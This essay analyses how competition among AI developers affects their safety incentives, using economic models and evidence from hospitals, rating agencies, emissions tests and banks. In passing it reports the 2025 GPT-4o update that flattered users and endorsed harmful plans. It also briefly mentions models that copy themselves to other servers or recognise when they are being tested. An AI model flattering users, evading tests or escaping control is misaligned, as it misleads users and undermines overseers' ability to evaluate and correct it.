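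Surveys that cover all suppliers suggest that firms add model developers more often than they replace them. According to figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 11% of business teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a company they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Because the market is growing fast, a developer can overtake a rival by attracting new spending, even if few of the rival's customers leave.

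Switching models may get harder as AI agents start to work inside companies' own systems. The OECD warns that security worries could raise the cost of switching and favour large firms that sell models and security products together.

### What has happened to prices

The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, and Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis kept that figure in their 2026 version. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index fell less partly because it covers the whole market, while Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability that soon became ordinary.

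On OpenRouter, however, the average price paid for input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025, because buyers kept moving to better models. Agents also use many more tokens per task, so the OECD expects that the cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall.

Before the price cuts of 2026, leading developers seldom changed a model's price after releasing it. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights, changed price in only 1.8% of the weeks observed, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. The leading developers competed by releasing better models at similar prices. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly updated its model soon after a rival took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard. An entrant at the frontier therefore has to expect incumbents to respond with better models as well as lower prices.

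Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but in December 2025 they accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens processed through OpenRouter. This suggests that buyers don't see the products as equally good. They may notice differences in quality that the tests don't measure, or they may be paying for privacy, customer support or a familiar name.

### From natural monopoly to fierce competition

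In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for frontier models to tend towards natural monopoly. Their revised paper of November 2024 describes "fierce competition". The top model on the LMSYS leaderboard would beat the fourth-placed one in only 57.7% of comparisons, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

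Korinek and Vipra kept their view of the costs, but rivals had caught up faster than the first version of their paper allowed for, and investors were willing to fund those rivals in the hope of very large profits later. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of internet platforms, when many companies lost money until one or a few survivors dominated.

How many developers survive depends on whether the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market. Suppose developers together earn $30 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year to keep up. The market can then support three of them. If that cost triples while earnings only double, the market can support two.

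Korinek and Vipra also describe how a developer with a better model can use it to speed up its own research, build the next model sooner and widen its lead. If that happens, followers could no longer count on catching up within months, and the evidence from 2024 and 2025 would be a poor guide to the future.

For now, models at the frontier and models near it form two separate markets. The market near the frontier is easy to enter, and prices there fall quickly. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 models, up from 22. Many buyers are content with these models. In December 2025, models that scored clearly below the best one available processed nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter. Profits are thinner in this market, though. China's six leading AI companies, several of which publish their models' weights, earn about 10% as much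 from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

Few developers have entered the market at the frontier itself. Of the 85 developers whose models had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025, 75 specialised in open-weight models. The other ten sold closed models, and no new closed-model developer had appeared since April. Epoch AI identified OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI as the five companies with the most computing power for frontier work in late 2025. The OECD found eight developers offering the best performance available at some price, up from two developers three years earlier, but a developer can qualify by selling a modest model very cheaply.

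The lead still changes hands. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. But these were mostly companies already at or near the frontier taking business from one another. Each leader is threatened more by the other leaders' next releases than by newcomers. Followers give it a further reason to hurry, because within months they offer cheap substitutes for its current model.

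## Whether buyers can see safety and pay for it

Cheap substitutes make a leading developer's customers quicker to leave over price. Whether the developer then spends less on safety depends on how quickly the same customers would leave over safety. In 1954, Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out a formula for weighing customers' responses to price and advertising. Gaynor (2006) applied it to quality in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?*, a review commissioned by the US Federal Trade Commission.

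### The Dorfman-Steiner rule

Suppose a firm sells a product of quality z at price p. Each unit costs c to make, plus d for each step of quality, so the firm's margin per unit is p − c − dz. Buyers' price elasticity, εp, is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. Their quality elasticity, εz, is the percentage of sales it gains when it raises quality by 1%.

Raising the price by 1% brings in an extra 1% of p on every unit but loses εp% of sales, each of them worth one margin. The firm gains from raising its price until the two effects are equal:

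margin = p / εp

Raising quality by 1% costs an extra 1% of dz on every unit and wins εz% more sales, each again worth one margin. The firm gains from improving quality until

dz = εz × margin

Putting the first equation into the second gives the Dorfman-Steiner rule:

dz / p = εz / εp

The share of its price that the firm spends on quality equals buyers' sensitivity to quality divided by their sensitivity to price. With a quality elasticity of 0.4 and a price elasticity of 2, the firm spends 20% of its price on quality. If new rivals double buyers' sensitivity to price but not to quality, the share falls to 10%, whereas it stays at 20% if they double both.

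Even if developers spend a constant share of the price on quality, they can end up spending less per unit, because entry also lowers the price. Suppose each unit costs 30 to make before any spending on quality, and the elasticities are the same at every price.

| Price elasticity | Quality elasticity | Share of price spent on quality | Price | Spending on quality per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
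| 4 | 0.4 | 10% | 46 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20% | 55 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 30% | 67 | 20 |

If entry doubles only the price elasticity, spending on quality falls by more than three-quarters. If it also doubles the quality elasticity, spending still falls by almost half. Spending would stay at 20 a unit only if the quality elasticity tripled when the price elasticity doubled.

Testing an AI model costs roughly the same however many tokens the developer later sells. For costs of this kind, such as advertising, Dorfman and Steiner's rule sets the budget as a share of the firm's revenue. A developer that cuts its price but sells enough extra tokens to keep its revenue steady therefore has more reason to keep up its testing than one that loses revenue to a rival.

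The formula assumes that the firm already has some control over its price, and Gaynor does not treat more quality as always better. A firm with few rivals may spend more on quality than its buyers think it is worth. It may also spend too little because, as the economist Michael Spence explained in 1975, a firm that offers everyone the same quality sets it to suit the buyers who are about to leave and ignores those who would stay anyway. If hospitals would pay a great deal for a safer model but have nowhere else to go, while the customers who might leave are hobbyists who care little about safety, the developer sets its safety to suit the hobbyists.

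The order in which firms choose quality and price can make matters worse. Gaynor describes two models, by Kamien and Vincent and by Ma and Burgess, in which firms choose quality first. Each firm expects a price war to eliminate its gains from better quality, so it chooses lower quality at the start. AI developers also do much of their safety work before they set a price.

If buyers cannot detect a change in safety, the quality elasticity of their demand is zero, and so is the firm's most profitable level of spending on that safety.

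### Reputation as a way to pay for hidden quality

Buyers who cannot judge a product's quality when they buy it may learn it later and stop buying. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that this threat can keep a seller honest, but only if the price is high enough to make repeat business worth protecting. Carl Shapiro (1983) developed the idea in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*.

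The firm in the earlier example could save 5 a unit by skipping a safety measure that buyers cannot see. With the measure, a unit costs 15. Suppose buyers always find out within a year and never return, and the firm's investors want 10% a year. An extra margin of 0.50 a unit, every year from now on, is worth 5 today, so a price of 15.50 is just enough to keep the firm careful.

Now suppose the chance of discovery is only one in twenty each year. The premium equals the saving times the interest rate, divided by the yearly chance of discovery, so it must be twenty times as large. The firm then needs a price of 25. If rivals push the price down to 20, its margin falls to 5 and skipping the measure is more profitable than keeping it.

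Klein and Leffler's answer is that buyers who understand the arithmetic will refuse to pay 20, since they know that no seller can afford to be honest at that price. Newcomers then cannot win customers by charging less, and instead spend the extra profit on things they would lose if they left, such as a well-known brand. In Shapiro's version, a new firm sells at a loss until buyers have learned to trust it. Reputation therefore depends on the sunk costs that Baumol's theory assumes away, and a hit-and-run entrant has no reputation to lose.

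Buyers may not be that shrewd. In a 2003 model that Gaynor summarises, Rachel Kranton showed that the premium can collapse if a firm can win customers with a lower price and then keep them. The argument is also much weaker for an AI company's internal safeguards than for faulty answers, because a customer may never discover that the safeguards are missing.

### Hospitals with and without price competition

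England has let its hospitals compete twice, under different rules. In 1991 the government made hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) compete for contracts from health authorities and family doctors. Hospitals and these buyers negotiated prices, and nobody published figures on the quality of care.

In *Competition and Quality: Evidence from the NHS Internal Market 1991–9* (2008), Propper, Burgess and Gossage measured quality by deaths after heart attacks, and competition by the number of other hospitals within a 30-minute drive. They also used changes in policy as a check, because ministers promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997.

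Waiting times fell where hospitals faced more competition, but heart-attack death rates were higher. In an earlier version of the study (2003), the gap between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. According to Hospital Healthcare (2008), the loss of quality exceeded a 7% gain from better technology.

Buyers at the time wanted more operations and shorter queues, and could count both. In the terms of the rule, their elasticity was high for waiting times and close to zero for death rates. These buyers were professionals, so the result casts some doubt on the idea that large companies will see through an AI developer's claims. Propper and her co-authors acknowledged that hospitals may have cut corners in emergency care, where patients rarely choose the hospital, while improving care for patients who did have a choice, so the figures do not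 prove that care as a whole got worse.

The second reform, in 2006, gave patients the right to choose among at least four hospitals for planned treatment, and from 2008 they could choose any qualified provider. This time the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could not compete on price. It also published information on quality. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals before and after the change, reasoning that a right to choose matters more where there are several hospitals to choose from. According to Propper's summary of the results in *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS* (2013), deaths from heart attacks and from all causes fell further in competitive areas. Patients also spent less time in hospital for planned surgery, and overall spending did not rise. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate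 study of the same reform, also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive markets.

Later work suggests a smaller gain. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed patients from 2002 to 2010 and accounted for the different risks of different types of heart attack. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among 288,279 heart-attack patients or 214,103 stroke patients. Deaths after hip fracture fell by 0.62 percentage points, against an average death rate of 3.5%, but the margin of error included reductions close to zero.

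There is evidence that price competition harmed hidden quality, but the mechanism is clearer than the size of the effect. The evidence that competition at fixed prices improved quality is modest. Theory still supports the contrast, because hospitals can compete only on quality when the price is fixed above the cost of treating one more patient. AI developers set their own prices and their safeguards are hidden, so the market for AI models looks more like the hospital market of the 1990s.

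### When the customer wants leniency

The hospitals' patients wanted to survive, but some customers prefer a product that is worse for other people, and better information will not lead those customers to choose a safer one.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors read it for free and want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

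*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's market share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond prices less closely. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Uninformative ratings would give a ratio of 1.

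Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where default was hard to predict. They predicted defaults from company accounts, and the predictions were no less accurate where Fitch was strong. They thought lost reputation premiums were the most likely explanation. A bad rating may take ten years or more to come to light, so an agency will be strict only if it expects large profits in the distant future, and a third competitor reduced those profits.

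They did not claim that competition always has this effect. A study they cite found that the quality of ratings improved when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers in competition with a single older agency. Share analysts also seem to do better work under competition, but unlike rating agencies, they are paid indirectly by investors, and their forecasts soon turn out right or wrong.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenged the result itself. They found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two large agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker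 and Milbourn's explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not settle whether it holds for the rating industry.

Vehicle emissions tests give clearer evidence. New York State licenses private garages to test cars for pollution at a fixed price. Drivers want to pass whatever their cars emit, and garages want the drivers' future repair business. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so with each extra competitor, about one in a hundred cars that would otherwise fail passes. The first competitor had about three times as much effect as the average one.

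Several further checks point to cheating by the garages. Garages that test only their own company's vehicles have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars built from 1996 to 2000, whose computerised test is easier to cheat, but had almost no effect on newer cars. It also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

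New garages reacted to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead the race to the bottom. Their estimates also allow a milder reading. With no competitors nearby, a new garage had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. On those figures, a new garage is more lenient than an established one only when it has five or more rivals nearby.

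When prices were fixed, the 2006 hospitals improved care and New York's garages committed fraud, because both competed on whatever their customers could see and wanted. An attacker choosing between AI models wants a provider with lax checks, like a driver whose car pollutes too much to pass inspection. To a lesser extent, so does an honest user who is tired of refusals.

### Grades on the restaurant door

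If customers want safety, an outside inspector can make it visible to them. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

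The last of those figures has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case with more data and traced the fall in illness to the end of a salmonella outbreak in southern California. Customers may well have rewarded good grades without becoming any healthier. A grade changes how much firms spend on the things the inspector scores, which may not be what makes people ill.

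Even so, the scheme had advantages that are hard to reproduce for AI. Diners bear the risk and see the grade when choosing where to eat. The county inspected the restaurants, did not depend on them for business, and required all of them to take part.

### What AI users reward

Developers train chatbots directly on users' reactions to what the chatbots say. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though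 some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Individual users had preferred the worse model, but the public noticed the fault within days because people posted its strangest answers online. Few safety problems are so easy to spot in a single answer.

Later experiments have confirmed that people like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

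Users showed the same preference when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had reduced flattery in the new model from 14.5% of replies to under 6% in a test designed to provoke it. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The complaints may have come from a small minority. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

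Refusals also reduce users' goodwill toward a developer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Stefan Pasch, 2025) examined nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, the site behind the LMSYS leaderboard. Models that refused on ethical grounds won much less often than models that answered, and less often than models that said they lacked the ability. Users penalized refusals less when the request was plainly sensitive and the refusal was detailed.

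How a model refuses may matter more to users than whether it refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but withheld dangerous details drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. A developer that invests in more careful refusals can therefore please users without giving up much protection, and competition would reward it. But the reward would be for tact rather than safety, since a model that gave the dangerous details just as politely would presumably please users at least as much.

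### What business customers ask about

Companies have more reason than individuals to care about safety and more means of checking it, but they mostly ask about risks to themselves. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in AI companies, reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when heads of technology chose a model. One of them said that most models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered much more.

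Once several models pass a buyer's threshold, extra quality wins few additional sales while a lower price wins more, so the share worth spending on quality falls. Security is the exception in the survey, because a leak would hurt the buyer. But a bank that insists on a say in where its data goes has little reason to ask how the developer would stop a model from copying itself to another company's servers.

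A business can also use a contract to secure notice of security incidents, an outside audit or the right to leave. Such terms let the customer see some safety measures that would otherwise be hidden, and a large customer's audit may protect smaller customers that could not have asked for one. Contracts work less well when the developer does not know how its model will behave.

### Safety ratings of developers

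The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade developers on areas such as risk assessment and planning for loss of control. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) failed. No company scored above a D for planning how to keep very capable systems under control.

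Anthropic's growing share of business spending is weak evidence that customers reward good safety grades, because OpenAI had the second-best grade and lost share. Anthropic's models were also especially popular with programmers, which would explain its growth even if customers ignored the index. DeepSeek got an F and remained one of the most popular developers of open-weight models.

Nobody appears to have tested whether such grades change purchases, as Jin and Leslie did for restaurant grades. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could do so by showing a safety grade beside each model's price to some customers but not others, then comparing what the two groups bought. The index is unlikely to have a large effect, because it grades companies rather than individual models and customers have to go looking for it.

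The credit-rating case is a warning against letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators. If evaluators compete for that work, a strict one risks losing the contract. The Future of Life Institute does not sell ratings to the companies it grades, but it depends on them for much of the information it would need to grade them accurately.

### The case for fierce competition

Writers who favour more entry make the strongest claims for buyers' power. Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, written for the Civitas Institute at the University of Texas, that a concentrated industry stagnates and serves the public badly. In the nineteenth century Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph, charged 38 cents to send ten words when twenty words cost 25 cents in England. Frazier also argues that heavy regulation of new drugs protects large pharmaceutical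 companies from competitors that might bring out safer medicines sooner.

In Frazier's account, competition would produce well-aligned AI if buyers understood the risks of each product and could choose from a wide range of models with different prices, abilities and levels of safety. Frazier thinks the first condition is coming closer as researchers publish more about how models behave and new laws require developers to disclose safety information. The second is some way off, since OpenAI had about 60% of the consumer market. If both conditions were met, a large company choosing between two equally capable models would pick the safer one. Frazier suggests that safety concerns may already make corporate leaders slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT, but gives no sales figures.

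Part of this argument fits the evidence well. A company will prefer a model that does not invent facts or leak the company's files, and it needs another supplier to switch to if its current supplier's model does either. Reputation gives a seller a reason to maintain quality only if its customers can leave. Johannes Hörner made this point formally in 2002. Becker and Milbourn conceded it when they suggested that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, so too few sellers can be as bad for quality as too many.

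Frazier's comparison assumes equal capability and leaves out price. In a highly competitive market, the careful developer's model may cost more. If it does, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two elasticities, which new competitors can raise or lower. The telegraph example is about price, which every customer could see, so it provides no evidence about a quality hidden from customers.

New York's garages roughly met both of Frazier's conditions, since drivers had many to choose from and knew the value of a lenient test. They used that knowledge to get dirty cars passed. More information about a model's safeguards could help attackers choose in the same way, and buyers have little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on strangers. Frazier concedes that having many frontier developers might make loss of control or model theft more likely, but considers the stagnation caused by concentration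 a more certain harm.

Some of Frazier's remedies, such as public support for shared research on problems like alignment, would help even if buyers stayed as they are. Such research would make safety cheaper for every developer, including new ones. In the first row of the table above, halving the cost of each step of quality doubles quality while spending stays at 20 a unit and the price at 100. But where buyers don't respond to safety at all (an elasticity of zero), a firm that follows profit alone will buy none, however cheap it becomes.

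## What a developer stands to lose from an accident

A developer may pay for safeguards its customers never see, because a bad enough accident could put it out of business. Regulators might close it, victims' claims might bankrupt it, or investors might withdraw their money. The developer would then lose its franchise value, the profits it expected to earn by staying open.

### The saving against the risk

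Suppose a firm can save 1 this year by skipping a safety measure, and that skipping it adds a 2% chance of an accident that closes the firm. It earns the same profit every year, and a profit next year is worth 0.9 of the same profit today. All its future profits are then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to nine times one year's profit. Cutting the corner pays when

saving > chance of the accident × value of the profits it would forfeit

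With a yearly profit of 10, the firm has 90 to lose. A 2% chance of losing that is an expected loss of 1.8, which is more than the saving, so the safety measure is worthwhile. With a yearly profit of 4, the firm has 36 to lose and the expected loss is 0.72, so it skips the measure. The measure is worthwhile only when yearly profit is above about 5.6.

New competitors can push a firm below that line by squeezing its profit or by shortening the time it expects to last. If the firm still earns 10 a year but has a 20% chance each year of losing its business to a rival, its future profits are worth only about 26, and the expected loss from cutting the corner is 0.51. In a perfectly contestable market, the firm earns no more than its normal return, so it has no franchise value to lose and any saving is enough reason to cut the corner.

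### Banks with something to lose

Economists developed this argument for banks. If a bank makes risky loans and the borrowers repay, the owners keep the gains. If the borrowers default and the bank fails, much of the loss falls on depositors or on the public fund that insures them. But the owners also lose the right to keep running the bank, and economists call the value of that right the bank's charter value.

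Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used charter value to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. On this account, growing competition made charters less valuable, so banks took on riskier assets and held less capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). Banks with more valuable charters did hold more capital. This fits the theory, but good management might also make a bank both profitable and prudent, regardless of competition.

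In 2000, Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz built a formal model in which banks compete by paying depositors higher interest, which lowers profits until gambling pays better than prudence. They also showed why forcing banks to hold more capital can lead them to gamble. Suppose the firm in the example earns 6 a year, so that its expected loss is 1.08 and it is careful. A regulator then makes it keep 20 in reserve, at a cost of 3 a year. An accident would now cost it the reserve too, but its profit has halved, so it has 27 + 20 to lose. Its expected loss falls to 0.94, and it cuts the corner. They proposed combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit interest, which would protect profits.

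John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reached the opposite conclusion in 2005, using a model in which borrowers choose how much risk to take. Competition makes loans cheaper, so borrowers keep more of the profit from a safe project and have less reason to gamble. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo later pointed out that cheaper loans also reduce the interest from borrowers who repay, which banks need to cover losses on those who don't. In their model, risk can fall as the first few rivals arrive and rise again as more follow. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a customer who pays less for a model and spends the savings on checking its work, though customers don't have to do this.

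The best test of the threat of entry comes from small American towns in the nineteenth century. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied national banks, which the federal government chartered, between 1867 and 1904. Founding a national bank required at least $50,000 in capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and at least $100,000 in a larger one. The latest census determined which minimum applied, and existing banks did not have to raise more capital. So when a census put a town just over 6,000, the only change for an existing bank was that it became harder for a rival to enter. Banks had no deposit insurance or central bank to rescue them, and each could run only one office.

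In a 2019 version of the study, Carlson and colleagues found that towns just above the line gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer national banks over the next ten years than towns just below it, a big difference given that almost all of these towns had only one or two. Existing banks in the protected towns held more capital, and their lending grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less, against average growth of about 27%. They were also about 5 percentage points less likely to fail. Lending slowed soon after the census, before entry could have made much difference, and the effect also appeared in towns where the number of banks never changed. The threat of entry was therefore enough to change what banks did.

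The caution had a drawback, because farm output per head was lower in the protected towns. The estimated 5-point reduction in failures is also inexact. It cannot describe a typical bank, because only about 4% of banks failed in an average decade. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* and found that most results held up, though the choice of towns and control variables could affect them.

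Modern evidence is more divided. When American states let banks open more branches, Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found that the banking system became safer, but a later study of the same reforms found that banks took more risk. Economists who pooled published estimates from many countries found that competition's average effect on bank safety was close to zero. Lower profits can make banks less careful, but other effects of competition often offset this.

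### Losses now and profits later

OpenAI is losing money, but it still has a lot to lose from an accident because its investors are paying for profits they expect later. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025. At that valuation, a 2% chance of ruin would cost the owners an expected $6 billion, which would justify a lot of testing.

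The expected profits motivate care only if the company survives long enough to earn them. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt from the cost of an accident or from poor business. The firm may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears an accident, but it takes too little if it mainly fears poor business. Studies have linked low operating margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries.

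The same rule shows why a very valuable future business may not make a developer more careful. Suppose that skipping a test raises the chance of a ruinous accident by two percentage points, but also lets the developer release its model in time to reassure investors, which lowers its chance of running out of money by the same amount. The two effects on survival cancel out, so the developer skips the test to save the cost of running it, whether the future business is worth $300 billion or $3 trillion.

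As long as investors will cover its losses, how careful a developer is depends on the profits it expects. When it doubts that they will, its current losses matter more. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a report that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic is exposed too, because its customers have not matched its commitments to buy computing power. Both companies probably have more reason to fear running short of money than a ruinous accident, at least in any given year.

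Google is different because its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money elsewhere. In mid-2025 Trout put the net assets and yearly revenues of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. Companies this rich can fund an AI business through years of losses, so they have less need to rush a release to raise money.

Whether diversified companies have more to lose from an accident depends on how far the damage spreads. Suppose two companies each earn 4 a year from AI, and one also earns 40 from advertising. If an accident closes only the AI business, each loses 36, and neither has enough reason to pay for the safety measure. If the accident also costs the diversified company a tenth of its advertising profit, that company loses another 36. Its expected loss doubles to 1.44, which makes the safety measure worth paying for. However, a diversified company can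 limit the damage by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary whose debts it does not have to pay.

An accident at one developer might also damage the others. Trout compares this risk to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Each developer would then have a stake in its rivals' safety but little control over it. Suppose the firm that earns 10 a year has four careless rivals, each with a 2% chance per year of an accident that would close the industry. The firm's future is now worth about 49 rather than 90, and the expected loss from its own carelessness drops from 1.8 to 0.98. That is just below the 1 it saves by being careless, so the careful firm becomes careless too.

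### Harm beyond what a firm can lose

Suppose the accident in the example would also do 1,000 of damage to outsiders. At a 2% chance, their expected loss is 20, while the firm that earns 10 a year has an expected loss of only 1.8. The firm would skip a safety measure that cost 5, although society as a whole would be much better off with it. The firm would have to earn more than 110 a year for its own expected loss to match that of outsiders.

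When new rivals cut the firm's profit from 10 to 4, it stops paying for safety measures that cost between 0.72 and 1.8. Measures that cost between 1.8 and 20 would also be worth having, but the firm doesn't pay for them even when it is protected from new rivals. For accidents on this scale, shielding developers from competition would therefore close very little of the gap between the safety measures they pay for and those worth having.

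The law can close more of it by making developers pay for the harm they do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out how much a single developer should pay. Its new model is either safe or unsafe. A safe model earns the developer a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe that costs society D, of which the developer pays L. If it must release the model now or never, the developer does so when the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L). Society gains from the release when that chance is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D). The two limits match when

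L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose the harm is 100 and the consumer benefit is 4. The right liability is 20, and the developer then releases the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 21, which is the best threshold for society. If the developer had to pay the full 100, it would hold back any model with a risk of 1% or more, including many that would do more good than harm, because it gets none of the consumers' benefit. If it paid only 5, it would release models with a risk of almost 1 in 6.

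Choi and colleagues show that the formula still holds if the developer can postpone the release and test the model first. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 47% of unsafe models. Otherwise, the best choice is to release at once or never. Models that recognise when they are being tested make that standard harder to meet. The result also depends on the assumption that the developer can withdraw an unsafe model after the first catastrophe and prevent further harm, which would be harder if the model had copied itself to other companies' computers.

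Competition affects the formula because C is the ratio of the consumers' benefit to the developer's profit. If the threat of entry makes the developer give half its profit to customers through lower prices, C rises from 4 to 9 and the right liability falls from 20 to 10. If the law keeps liability at 20 and the developer is able to pay it, the developer becomes too cautious, because it gains less from a release but owes just as much if things go wrong. In the franchise-value argument, lower profits have the opposite effect, because the firm is risking its own future profits and has less to lose.

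Many developers might not be able to pay for the harm an accident causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". A firm with assets of 5 that faces a bill of 20 will act as if the bill were 5, because bankruptcy limits its loss to what it owns. T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that such a firm may spend more on safety than Shavell's argument suggests, because if an accident happens, that money would have gone to the victims anyway. This effect is small when an accident is unlikely, so it would add little to spending on preventing rare catastrophes.

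Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. This is a mild test, because a catastrophe could cost much more than $20 billion. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and consumers gained four times as much as the developer, the formula would call for liability of $200 billion.

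### Bonds for Texas oil producers

Texas has tried to deal with firms too poor to pay for the damage they cause. Oil and gas companies are supposed to plug their wells when production ends, to stop them polluting groundwater and leaking methane. A small company could take the profits and go bankrupt, leaving the state with "orphan" wells. A 2001 law made every company buy a bond or insurance to cover damage beyond its own assets, starting when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

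Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened next. The table uses figures from the paper's online appendix to show the percentage of companies producing before 1997 that left the industry in each year, counted from March.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
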